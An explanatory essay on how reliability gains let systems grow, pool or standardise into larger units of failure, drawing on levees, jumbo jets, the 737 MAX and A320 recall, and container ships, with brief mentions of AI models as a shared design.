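# How safety improvements lead to fewer but larger failures, from jumbo jets to AI models

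## How better safety can make the worst failure larger

When a technology becomes more reliable, people often build it bigger, connect more of it together or copy one design more widely. Failures become rarer, but the largest possible failure grows. Aircraft, container ships, power grids, financial clearing houses and shared software have all followed this pattern, and a few artificial intelligence (AI) models now serve very many people. Whether better safety caused the growth is a separate question from whether total harm rose or fell.

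The unit of failure is the largest set of people, goods or services that one fault can harm or disable at once. It can be a ship, a grid, or every copy of a program. A thousand computers in a thousand offices form a single unit of failure if one bad update can stop them all. Frequency is how often failures happen, and severity is how much harm each one does. Expected loss is the average loss per year, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its yearly probability and adding the results. The tail is the part of the distribution of losses that contains the rare, very large ones. Two systems can have the same expected loss but very different tails.

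### The arithmetic of fewer, larger units

A transport system could carry 10,000 people in a thousand small vehicles, or in a hundred large ones that are each ten times as reliable.

| | Small units | Large units |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 1,000 | 100 |
| People in each | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that a unit fails in a year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected failures per year | 10 | 0.1 |
| Expected people lost per year | 100 | 10 |
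| Worst single loss | 10 | 100 |
| Expected cost per year, if cost is the square of the loss | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The large units have a much lower expected loss, with 90 fewer people lost in an average year, but their worst single loss is ten times larger. Losing 100 people at once may be worse than losing 10 people on ten occasions, because rescue services run out of capacity, an insurer fails or a town loses most of its working adults. If harm grows with the square of the number of people lost, as in the last row, the yearly harm is 10 × 10² = 1,000 for the small units and 0.1 × 100² = 1,000 for the large ones, which cancels the whole safety gain.

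Suppose P people are divided into units of size s, and each unit has a yearly probability p of failing and losing everyone in it. The expected yearly loss is P × p people, regardless of s. But if harm grows as the number of people lost in a failure raised to the power a, the expected harm is P × p × s^(a−1). With a = 2, units ten times larger must be ten times less likely to fail to keep expected harm the same; with a = 3, they must be a hundred times less likely. Much of the disagreement over concentration is about the value of a, which engineering tests can't settle because it is partly a judgement about how bad large disasters are.

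Even when every unit fails independently, a lower average loss can come with a higher chance of an extreme loss. The small units lose 200 people in a year only if 20 of them fail, which happens about once in 300 years. The large units lose that many if only two fail, which happens about once in 215 years, even though their average loss is ten times lower. A loss of 300 people occurs in less than one year in a million with the small units, but in about one year in 6,700 with the large ones.

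### Three routes to concentration

Better safety most directly makes the worst failure larger by allowing each unit to grow. Passengers, insurers and regulators will accept only so much risk from any one unit. If they accept an expected loss of 0.1 person per unit per year, a unit with a 1% chance of failing each year can carry 10 people, and one with a 0.1% chance can carry 100. These are the figures in the table, where the owners have used the entire safety gain to make units larger. Total expected loss still falls, but only because there are fewer units. If safer and cheaper transport attracts enough traffic to put a thousand of the large units in service, expected loss rises back to 100 people a year, and the worst single loss is still ten times what it was.

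Pooling joins separate units so that they share reserves and absorb one another's small shocks, which makes the larger unit itself the safety measure. If 100 power companies each keep spare capacity against their own independent breakdowns, they can join up and keep roughly a tenth of that total, because others usually have capacity to spare when one company has a breakdown. Ordinary failures become rarer for every member. But a shock larger than the shared reserve now reaches all of them, and it may spread as a cascade, in which each part that fails puts more load on the rest.

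Copying a design can make the worst failure larger even if the machines are no bigger and aren't connected. A design with a good record wins customers from worse ones, and after some years most customers depend on it. Each copy is small and rarely fails, but one flaw can now act as a common cause, a single fault that makes several seemingly separate units fail together. If a thousand vehicles carrying 10 people each all have the same defective part, the largest possible loss is 10,000 people, even though the fleet looks like the safe column of the table.

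### Why adding units cannot remove a shared error

The difference between separate units and apparently separate ones has an exact form. Let N instruments, or N advisers, each make an error with variance σ², and let any two of the errors have correlation ρ, so that their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so:

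Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero and ρσ² stays the same. We can treat each error as the sum of a part specific to that unit and a part that all the units share. Averaging cancels the specific parts, since some are too high and others too low. The shared part is the same in every unit, so all of it remains in the average, however many units there are.

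Even a modest correlation between units' errors removes most of the benefit of having many units. With ρ = 0.2, the variance of the average error is 0.28σ² for ten units and 0.208σ² for a hundred. Adding more units can never bring it below 0.2σ², which is the variance for five independent units.

The effect is stronger when failures are rare. If two units each fail with probability 0.1%, independently, both fail one time in a million. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, the chance of losing both rises to about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. Anyone who counts backups without estimating the correlation ρ can therefore underestimate the risk of losing them all by orders of magnitude. The same applies to AI models, and researchers have begun to measure how correlated their failures are.

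### Origins of the argument

The idea that size has its own dangers is older than any of these technologies. In *Possible Worlds and Other Essays*, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1927) considered a giant ten times as tall, wide and thick as a man. The giant would weigh a thousand times as much, but its bones would have only a hundred times the cross-section, so it would break a thigh with every step. The same geometry makes falls more dangerous for larger animals. Haldane wrote that a mouse can walk away from a fall down a thousand-yard mine shaft, while the same fall kills a man or a horse.

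Haldane also described how a limit on size gives way. Hardly any insect is much more than half an inch thick, because oxygen has to seep into its body through fine tubes; land crabs carry oxygen in their blood and so grow far larger. Human institutions have a best size too, in Haldane's view, and an invention can shift it. Greek democracy had to fit within earshot of an orator until representative government made a democratic nation possible. This is close to the growth route, with one gap. Haldane was asking whether a thing of a given size can work at all, and had nothing to say about a large thing that works nearly always and then fails. (Modellers of power grids have since looked for a best size with such failures in mind.)

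The behavioural half of the argument comes from Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago. In 1975 he studied the first American car safety rules, from 1966, which made seat belts and other devices compulsory. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls asking an assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules. The assistant could find no benefit. Drivers who felt safer had driven more recklessly, so accidents became more frequent but less harmful, and about as many drivers died as before. Economists call this risk compensation.

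Researchers still dispute how large the response is. Peltzman now describes the 1975 work as "primitive" but still holds to the theory. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some offsetting, but the devices' protective effect was much larger. The evidence on bicycle helmets is mixed. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) cites one study in which helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with them on.

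Peltzman found that accidents became more frequent and less severe, which is the reverse of the pattern described here, but the mechanism is the same. When a device gives people more safety than they would have chosen, they trade some of it for other things they want. Drivers trade it for speed, and shipowners and airlines can trade it for larger ships and planes.

Floods show how that trade can make the worst loss larger. The geographer Gilbert White began to question levees and dams in the 1930s while working for federal planning bodies in Washington. His 1942 dissertation, as Reuss (1993) summarizes it in *Water Resources People and Issues*, argued that flood-control structures sometimes fail, and that they can increase the damage when people who trust them live and invest on the land behind them. Geographers now call this the levee effect. A levee stops the small floods that would have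 kept people wary, and the flood that eventually tops it hits a town built on what used to be fields.

White later looked for evidence with five colleagues at Chicago. Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, a 1959 account, quotes their finding that average annual flood losses had kept rising even though the country had spent $4 billion on protection since 1936. Developers were moving onto flood plains as soon as the government announced new works, before construction had begun. Rising national losses prove little on their own, because a richer and more populous country has more to lose in any flood. The developers' timing is better evidence, because they were plainly reacting to the promise of protection.

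*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of annual land-use data. After a levee went up, building on the land behind it sped up more than in the surrounding county. In some counties, however, growth slowed after the levee, and the researchers think later regulation may have gradually reversed the trend.

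Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, followed neighbourhoods on either side of levee boundaries from 1940 onwards. House prices rose on the protected side, but population density rose or fell depending on the analysis, so the evidence for more property at risk is stronger than the evidence for more people at risk. They also simulated a levee that the government builds once and then leaves to decay. People and houses still keep arriving behind it, and the changes can last more than five decades, so the exposure lasts longer than the protection. Ouazad and Kahn call the result a spatial Peltzman effect.

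The sociologist Charles Perrow made the fullest case against concentration itself. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) dealt with systems so complex that their parts interact in ways no designer foresaw, and so tightly coupled that a small failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Two decades later, in *The Next Catastrophe*, he turned from the causes of failure to the size of what fails. He argued that organisations will always let some disasters through, so governments should shrink the targets as well as guard them. He listed concentrations of energy, such as ninety-ton tank cars of chlorine passing through cities; of population, such as pre-Katrina New Orleans, which he thought could have been a third of the size and still a great port; and of economic power, as in the electricity industry. In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he extended the list to software, noting how heavily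 American government departments and critical infrastructure depended on Microsoft's products.

Perrow's remedy is deconcentration, meaning any change that makes the unit of failure smaller or makes units fail independently. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recommends networks of modules built so that a failure in one does not spread to the next. He concedes that this cannot help everywhere, because nobody can shrink an earthquake zone and small targets do not stop an epidemic.

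Writing days after the tsunami of March 2011, Perrow (2011), in *Lessons from Fukushima*, argued that putting six reactors on one site, exposed to the same loss of power and the same flood, made the danger six times greater, and that spreading them out would have carried only a small economic penalty. Perrow does not mention that spreading them out would leave the expected number of flooded reactors unchanged unless the new sites were safer than the old one. If six separate sites each faced the same yearly chance of a tsunami as the single site, all six reactors would be much less likely to flood at once, but the chance of at least one flooding would be nearly six times higher. Dispersal would still be worthwhile if six simultaneous meltdowns are far worse than six spread over a century, which is plausible because one emergency crew can attend to only so many reactors.

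### Less experience to learn from

Engineers learn a great deal from failures, and a safer system gives them fewer to study. This drawback does not appear in any year's losses. In the worked example, the small units fail about 100 times in a decade, which is enough to estimate their failure rate to within roughly 10% and to expose many kinds of fault. The large units fail about once. They have a 37% chance of no failures in the decade, and they would still have a 14% chance if their true failure rate were twice what their builders believed. Collecting 100 failures from the large units would take a thousand years, far longer than the design would stay in use.

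People tend to know the failure rates of the largest units least well, and a long period without failures is weak evidence that the rate is low. Engineers therefore rely on calculation, simulation and experience with smaller versions. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Exploring the safety of super-sized structures* records concerns about all three from participants in a 2020 workshop. One complained of "little engineering research on low chance, high consequence events". Others warned that designers may carry over methods from smaller structures without noticing the added risk, and that a simulation gives false confidence when the real event is one its makers didn't think to include. Engineers could learn from near-misses instead of disasters, but the participants noted that reports of near-misses often get lost along the supply chain.

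Risk compensation is hard to measure even for cars, which have plenty of accidents to study. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that half a century of work has still not isolated how seat belts affect driving, largely because most of it relies on police reports. Those reports cover crashes, so they miss the belted driver who braked in time, or who took a bend faster because of the belt and didn't crash. We should not expect a precise figure for container ships or clearing houses, which have far fewer accidents to study.

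### The rival explanation, and four questions

Everything so far fits the explanation that safety improves first and size follows, but the main rival explanation reverses that order. Scale economies, the savings from making a unit larger, can drive growth whether or not safety improves. The simplest come from geometry, as in Haldane's comparison of mice with a man. Five thousand mice weigh as much as a man but have about seventeen times the surface, so they lose heat faster and eat about seventeen times as much. A large tank or hull likewise needs less steel for each ton it holds. On this account, owners build larger units because they cost less for their capacity, the size frightens insurers and regulators, and safety measures are then added to make it tolerable.

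Several of the same sources suggest that growth in size can have causes other than an earlier gain in safety. The Royal Academy of Engineering attributes the scale-up of structures to a quest for efficiency. Perrow blames weak antitrust enforcement for the merging of American airlines and the hub airports that followed, and thinks the hubs encouraged larger aircraft. Even the levee effect can run in reverse, with houses built before the protection. Ouazad and Kahn open with a passage from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who pointed out in 1977 that people will build on an unprotected flood plain if they expect the government to rescue them with a levee later. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a government that cannot bind itself to a long-term plan builds a much larger levee system than one that can, and draws three to four times as many people onto the flood plain.

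Both accounts can be true of the same technology. Economies of scale may give owners a reason to build larger units while poor reliability keeps them from doing so, and a safety gain then allows the growth they already wanted. The dates of safety gains and size increases help to distinguish the accounts, as does any rule that limited size and was relaxed when the safety record improved. If units grew just as fast in periods or places without a safety gain, economies of scale are the better explanation.

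Four questions cover the ground for any given technology:

1. Did failures become rarer? The count has to be per unit of use, such as flights or ship-years, because a growing industry can have more accidents while becoming safer.
2. Did the largest loss grow? This concerns the largest loss that one fault could cause, which may be far above anything that has happened yet.
3. Did the safety gain cause the growth? A technology can get both safer and bigger without one having led to the other.
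4. Did expected loss fall? It can fall while the tail gets worse, as in the worked example.

American levees hold back ordinary floods, but the largest loss grew wherever building followed the levee. People built there partly because of the protection and partly because they expected to be rescued. Whether levees reduce expected loss depends on whose losses are counted. Researchers at UC Davis estimated that the Sny Island levee system on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farming. But they also estimated that up to a third of the homes behind it face a higher risk of damage than they would with no levee, because a breach is so destructive. In their models, the levee also adds as much as eight feet of water to floods in Hannibal, Missouri.

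## Jumbo jets and aircraft that share one design

The de Havilland Comet, which in 1952 became the first jetliner to carry paying passengers, had 36 seats. Half a century later, regulators certified the Airbus A380 for up to 853 passengers. Fatal accidents became rarer much faster than aircraft became larger.

| Aircraft | First passengers | Seats in a standard layout | Fatal accidents per million jet flights |
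|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | about 140 | over 35 (1959) |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | about 366 | under 5 (1969) |
| Airbus A380 | 2007 | about 525 | 0.39 (2005) |

The two early rates are Boeing figures quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The last comes from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which gives 0.09 for 2025.

Between the 707 and the A380, seats rose by a factor of 3.75 and the fatal accident rate fell by a factor of about 90. If harm grows with the square of the number killed, the larger cabins multiply the harm per passenger by 3.75, which still leaves flying about 24 times less harmful per passenger than before. Size would cancel the whole gain only if the exponent a from the worked example were above 4.4, which is higher than most people would set it, because a crash 3.75 times as large would then be more than 300 times as bad.

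Total annual deaths have fallen too, even though there were about 20 times as many flights in 2025 as in 1965. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) records 30,434 deaths on board since 1959, including 1,115 in the last ten years. That is about 510 a year before 2016 and 112 a year since. The average fatal accident also killed fewer people on board, 36 in the last decade compared with 47 over the whole period.

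Both manufacturers leave out the worst crash of 2025 because investigators had not yet classified its cause. In June, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Including it raises the last decade's average to 136 deaths a year, still far below the earlier figure. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, does include it. By its count, which also covers propeller aircraft, accidents fell from 54 in 2024 to 51 in 2025. New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) reports that deaths nevertheless rose from 244 to 394. Accidents are now so rare that one crash of a large aircraft can account for most of a year's deaths, and the Air India crash accounted for more than 60% of those in 2025.

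### What one accident can cost

On 27 March 1977 a bomb at the airport on Gran Canaria diverted traffic to the small airport of Los Rodeos on Tenerife, where two 747s were on the same runway in fog. The KLM captain began the take-off without clearance and struck a Pan Am aircraft that was still taxiing. The collision killed 583 of the 644 people on the two aircraft and remains the deadliest accident in aviation.

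The deadliest accident involving a single aircraft happened on 12 August 1985, when a Japan Airlines 747 crashed into a mountain, killing 520 of the 524 people on board. Seven years earlier the aircraft had scraped its tail on landing, and Boeing's repair team had spliced the rear pressure bulkhead incorrectly. When the bulkhead finally burst, the escaping air blew off most of the tail fin and cut the lines of all four hydraulic systems.

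The four hydraulic systems were the 747's main defence against this kind of loss. Joe Sutter, who led the design, told Smithsonian Magazine that the aircraft had four flight control systems, four hydraulic systems and four landing gears because "you know things are going to happen". But all four hydraulic systems had pipes running through the tail, so one burst bulkhead disabled them all.

No aviation accident since Tenerife has killed as many people, but the largest possible death toll has grown. The densest A380 layout in airline service has 615 seats, so a similar collision between two of them could kill more than 1,200 people.

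### A safety target that ignores seats

Regulators do not require larger airliners to be more reliable than smaller ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a system failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Regardless of the number of seats, no single failure may have that result, and each catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

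The figure dates from the certification of Concorde, which carried about 100 passengers. British regulators in the 1960s took the chance of a severe accident to be about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents, which left one in ten million for systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them:

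10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the number ever since.

For small aircraft, the limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure varies by class. In FAA guidance from 2011, it ranges from one in a million per hour for light aircraft with a single piston engine to one in a billion for commuter aircraft, which have at most 19 passenger seats. The classes depend on weight, engines and type of use, and the limits follow each class's accident history. The limit does not get stricter for aircraft above commuter size. Even the European rules for air taxis, which cover aircraft with up to nine passengers, apply the one-in-a-billion limit to their stricter category.

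The permitted risk per hour is the same for every size of airliner, so the rules effectively set a = 1. If a were 2, a 500-seat aircraft would have to be five times as reliable as a 100-seat one.

The sociologist John Downer observes in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that aviation's working definition of safety is based almost entirely on how often aircraft crash rather than how many people survive.

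The target is also fairly loose in practice. If each of a hundred conditions is allowed a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, the target would allow almost eight catastrophic system failures over the 78.3 million hours that Boeing counts for the world's jets in 2025. There were four fatal accidents from all causes that year, including the Air India crash. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals. The target also does not cover what happened at Tenerife or in Japan, because it applies to systems, and the FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on mistakes by crews or mechanics.

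### Did reliability make the jumbo possible?

Most of the fall from the 1959 rate of over 35 fatal accidents per million flights happened before the first 747 carried a passenger, which fits the idea that safety came first. At the 1959 rate, the 35 million flights of 2025 would have produced more than 1,200 fatal accidents, so an industry of today's size depends on the improvement. But that explains why people fly so often, not the size of each aircraft.

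The people who wanted the 747 talked mainly about cost and crowding. Juan Trippe, the head of Pan Am, asked Boeing for an aircraft about two and a half times the size of the 707 because traffic was growing quickly and airports were filling up. Aviation Week's *From Safety To Simulation* calls the design "born of necessity". According to the National Academies Press's *Engineering and the Advancement of Human Welfare*, the 747 cut the cost per passenger-mile by 20 to 30 percent.

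Much of the extra safety came with the larger size. Boeing's *Safety Firsts* (2022) lists the 747's innovations, including triple redundancy in all major systems, a third spar in each wing, four main landing gears, of which it needs only two, and full-motion simulators for training. This is closer to the rival explanation, in which size comes first.

Insurers had the strongest reason to insist that aircraft become reliable before they became larger, and they were worried about jumbo jets. *Jumbo Jet Travel* (The Press, 1970) reported a warning to airline officers that if a jumbo carrying 350 American lawyers crashed, the cost at $300,000 each could exceed $100 million, excluding the aircraft. Alexander recalls in *Jumbo headaches* that the first jumbos combined huge values with unproven technology. A paper for the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries estimated around 2000 that a collision between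 two full 747s could cost over $3 billion, more than the entire aviation insurance market collected in premiums that year.

Their worry did not stop the aircraft. When hijackers destroyed a Pan Am 747 in September 1970, Time reported that private insurers would offer only partial war-risk cover on 747s, and that the US government had agreed to cover the rest on international flights. The government's share for that aircraft was about $9.7 million. So at least for this risk, the government removed the limit that insurers would have imposed, without any improvement in reliability.

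Insurers are poorly placed to set the limit. The General Insurance Association of Singapore's *Aviation Insurance* points out that the potential catastrophe grows in proportion to an aircraft's size, while the world has too few airliners for the law of large numbers to work properly. A new jumbo also had no claims record from which insurers could estimate its failure rate. Competition pulled prices down as well. Mackenzie (1995) describes how overcapacity kept reducing rates even just after a 747 ran off the runway in Hong Kong and produced a record hull claim of $145 million.

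Reliability seems to have been necessary for the jumbo jet, but it doesn't seem to explain why the jumbo was built. Nobody would have bought a 366-seat aircraft with the accident rate of 1959, but the push to build one came from seat costs and crowded airports. The sources here don't show any regulator or insurer raising a size limit because aircraft had become safer.

### How better engines made aircraft smaller

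In 1953 American rules began requiring twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, because an aircraft that loses one of its two engines has no backup for the other. This ruled out direct routes across most oceans, so airlines that wanted to fly long distances over water bought aircraft with three or four engines. Since engines are expensive to buy, fuel and maintain, it made sense to spread their cost over many seats.

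Jet engines turned out to fail far less often than the piston engines that prompted the rule. In 1985 the FAA let TWA fly twin-engine Boeing 767s up to 120 minutes from an airport, under extended-range rules for twins that became known as ETOPS. The limit rose to 180 minutes in 1988, and regulators have since approved some aircraft for more than five hours. An airline must show no more than 0.05 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that.

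Suppose each engine shuts down at a rate of λ per hour, and the nearest airport is T hours away. Either engine can fail first, at a combined rate of 2λ, and the other then has a probability of about λT of failing before the aircraft lands. For a 180-minute route at the permitted limit:

Rate of losing both engines = 2λ × λT = 2 × (0.00002)² × 3 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This is close to the one-in-a-billion target. Because λ appears twice, engines that are ten times as reliable make a double failure a hundred times less likely, which is how two engines could replace four.

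The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. In 1983 mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar. All three engines stopped near Miami before the crew restarted one and landed. The extended-range rules therefore restrict having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines of a twin-engine plane during one maintenance visit.

Airlines could now cross oceans in twin-engine aircraft with fewer seats. A 747-400 has about 416 seats in Boeing's standard layout, while a 787-8 has about 240. Smaller aircraft can fill their seats on routes between secondary cities, so passengers don't have to change planes at a large hub. Airbus had built the A380 expecting passengers to travel through those hubs. In February 2019, it announced that it would stop making the A380 after Emirates, by far the aircraft's largest customer, cut its order by 39 and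 chose smaller twin-engine A330s and A350s instead. Airbus delivered the last of 251 A380s to Emirates in December 2021, and Boeing delivered the last 747, the 1,574th, in January 2023.

In this case, a gain in reliability led to smaller aircraft, so a single crash put fewer people at risk. Fuel prices and passengers' preference for direct flights were major reasons for the shift, but airlines could not have acted on either without the change in the rules, whose conditions referred explicitly to engine reliability. This is better evidence that reliability affected aircraft size than any available for the growth of the 747. It suggests that greater reliability removes a constraint, and whether aircraft then get larger or smaller depends on economics. The trend toward smaller aircraft may not last, since Boeing designed its newest large twin-engine jet, the 777-9, for about 426 passengers.

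### The 737 MAX and the A320 recall

While long-haul aircraft became smaller, airlines bought thousands of copies of a few short-haul designs. A fault in one of these designs puts every aircraft that shares it at risk.

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an aircraft from the 1960s. Its larger engines sat further forward and changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a false reading led to the crash of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, which killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019, the same sequence killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

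China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March, after most other countries had done so. The grounding affected 387 aircraft at 59 airlines, which had been operating about 8,600 flights a week with them. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had rewritten the software to compare two sensors. By January 2020, Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion.

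The rule against single failures did not stop MCAS because Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic. Its engineers had assumed that pilots would recognise the activation and counter it within seconds. Congress responded with a law on certification in 2020. In guidance from 2024, the FAA asks manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times clearly.

The A320 recall involved many more aircraft. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots, and at least 15 people went to hospital after it diverted to Tampa. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer running a recent version of its software. On 28 November it told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft before their next normal flights. That was more than half of the A320 family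 and, by Boeing's count, about a fifth of all jetliners in service.

For most aircraft the remedy was to reload the previous version of the software, which took two or three hours. Avianca, with more than 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets for ten days of travel, and Jetstar in Australia cancelled about 90 flights. But by 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting. Even if all 6,000 had stayed on the ground for three days, the loss would have been 18,000 aircraft-days, against about 238,000 for the MAX. The A320 fault affected 15 times as many aircraft and cost less than a tenth as much flying time, because Airbus had an earlier version that it knew to be safe. (Faulty updates to office computers raise the same problem.)

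The computer at fault belongs to the system that has made this generation of aircraft so safe. Fly-by-wire controls put a computer between the pilot and the control surfaces, and it blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. Airbus credits the technology with a 91% fall in fatal loss-of-control accidents between the third and fourth generations of jets. It puts the rate of fatal accidents at 0.04 per million flights for the fourth generation and 0.14 for the third. The comparison slightly favors Airbus, because it counts the recent 737 MAX as third-generation and Airbus aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The trend is still clear, and airlines have responded to it and to lower fuel bills by buying more of the same few designs.

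### Why proven reliability needs many copies

Downer offers a deeper reason why aviation ends up with shared designs. No laboratory can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, since a single test unit would have to run for over 114,000 years without failing. Engineers therefore test parts at much lower levels of reliability and multiply the results, assuming that backups fail independently. The answer is accurate only to the extent that this assumption holds and the tests resemble real conditions. The Comet's pressure tests differed from flight in important ways, so investigators did not learn that its windows caused cracks at the corners until two aircraft had broken up.

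Yet airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer's explanation is that regulators rely on how earlier aircraft have performed, not on the calculations. They check that a new aircraft differs only slightly from earlier ones and expect it to do about as well. Manufacturers keep designs stable and wait for the military to try new ideas first. They also investigate every accident and correct the specific detail that caused it, which helps later aircraft only as long as their designs stay similar.

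Concorde is Downer's exception. Fourteen entered airline service and made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash, at Paris in 2000. That is a rate of 20 fatal crashes per million flights, about 40 times the average for all jets in Boeing's records. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. A single crash cannot quite establish that, because the 95% confidence range runs from about 0.5 to 110 per million, and its lower end is the jet average. His broader point still holds, because a fleet that small could never have made enough flights to show whether it was safe. The A380 has a similar problem. It has never had a hull loss, but even an aircraft type with a million flights and no fatal accident could have a true rate of three per million.

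The same arithmetic explains the preference for large fleets of a single design. Showing with 95% confidence that a design has fewer than 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights takes about 30 million flights without a fatal accident. A design that makes 15 million flights a year reaches that total in two years. If ten designs split those flights equally, each would need 20 years, and a lesson from one might not apply to the others. Downer finds roughly the same problem in nuclear power, where the 400 or so reactors are of many types and each is adapted to its site, so experience with one reveals little about the next.

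The MAX shows how the method can go wrong. Boeing and the FAA treated it as a small change to a trusted aircraft, but the long record of earlier 737s contained no information about MCAS. Downer had noted before the crashes that subtle differences in a new configuration "sometimes prove to be fateful". The A320 shows why airlines and regulators accept the risk. An incident on one flight over Florida exposed a flaw in 6,000 aircraft, and airlines corrected nearly all of them within four days. If those aircraft had been split evenly among ten designs, the flaw might have affected only 600, but there would also have been a tenth as many flights on which to discover it before someone died.

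## Very large container ships

Shipping companies measure a container ship by how many standard boxes it can hold. The unit is the TEU, or twenty-foot equivalent unit, a steel box 20 feet long, 8 feet wide and usually 8½ feet high. A 40-foot container counts as two TEU.

| Ship | Year | Capacity (TEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter Bay | 1969 | about 1,500 |
| Regina Maersk | 1996 | about 6,400 |
| Emma Maersk | 2006 | about 15,500 |
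| HMM Algeciras | 2020 | 23,964 |
| MSC Irina | 2023 | 24,346 |

The largest container ships grew about sixteenfold in half a century and then almost stopped growing. The Algeciras was the world's largest when gCaptain reported its launch. The Irina, ranked first in Marina Civil's *The world's largest containerships*, holds less than 2% more than the Algeciras. The CMA CGM Grand Palais, delivered in March 2026, is also a 24,000-TEU ship, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *World's largest LNG dual-fuel container ship delivered* (2026).

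### How many ships are lost

The insurer Allianz publishes a widely quoted annual count of lost ships, based on data from Lloyd's List Intelligence. Allianz Commercial's *Shipping losses hit all-time low despite increasing risks for the whole sector* (2024) reported 26 losses in 2023, compared with about 200 a year three decades earlier. Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2025* (2025) reported 27 losses in 2024, but the *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026) reported 79 for the same year.

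| Year of loss | First count | Count in 2025 review | Count in 2026 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 49 | 67 | 99 |
| 2023 | 26 | 35 | 56 |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 79 |

In 2025 Lloyd's List Intelligence revised its methods, added sources and satellite tracking, and found losses it had missed, particularly of non-merchant ships and ships that don't trade internationally. Early counts also tend to be too low because some losses take more than a year to confirm. The figure for 2023 had already risen from 26 to 35 before the revision. All the counts use the same size threshold of 100 gross tons, a measure of enclosed volume, so these "large ships" include many tugs and fishing boats.

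Each series is still usable if we compare it only with itself. Under the old method, losses halved from over 200 a year in the 1990s to 105 in 2015. Under the new one, they fell from an average of 111 a year in 2016–2020 to 70 in 2021–2025. The 2025 count is only 43 so far and will probably rise. Excluding 2025, the recent average is 77, which is 31% lower than in 2016–2020.

Container ships were only 33 of the 905 losses in the new series. Their losses fell from 21 in the first five years to 12 in the last five, while the container fleet's capacity grew by about half over the decade. Five of the 12 were in 2025, the most in any year since 2017, but with numbers this small, one bad year is weak evidence about the trend.

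### Why cargo fires get worse with size

In the worked example at the start, larger units could be as reliable as their builders managed to make them. Cargo fires are different, because a ship with more containers is more likely to carry one that ignites. Suppose each container has a small chance q of starting a serious fire during a voyage, and a fire ruins a fraction f of the cargo. For a ship with N containers:

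Expected loss per voyage ≈ Nq × fN = qfN² containers

Expected loss per container carried ≈ qfN

A ship with 20,000 containers would therefore lose, on average, ten times as large a share of its cargo as a ship with 2,000, even without counting large disasters as worse than small ones. This disadvantage disappears only if containers become safer or crews can confine fires. If every fire ruined the same number of containers, f would shrink as N grew, and the average share lost would not depend on the ship's size.

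Neither condition holds reliably. Allianz (2022) estimated that around 5% of containers may hold undeclared dangerous goods. Shipping cargo declared as dangerous costs more, so some shippers describe fireworks as toys or lithium-ion batteries as computer parts. The crew may then stow the container in the wrong place and fight a fire in the wrong way. Misdeclared cargo contributes to about a quarter of cargo-related incidents, according to industry reports cited by Allianz Commercial. Carriers have begun using AI to screen bookings for it.

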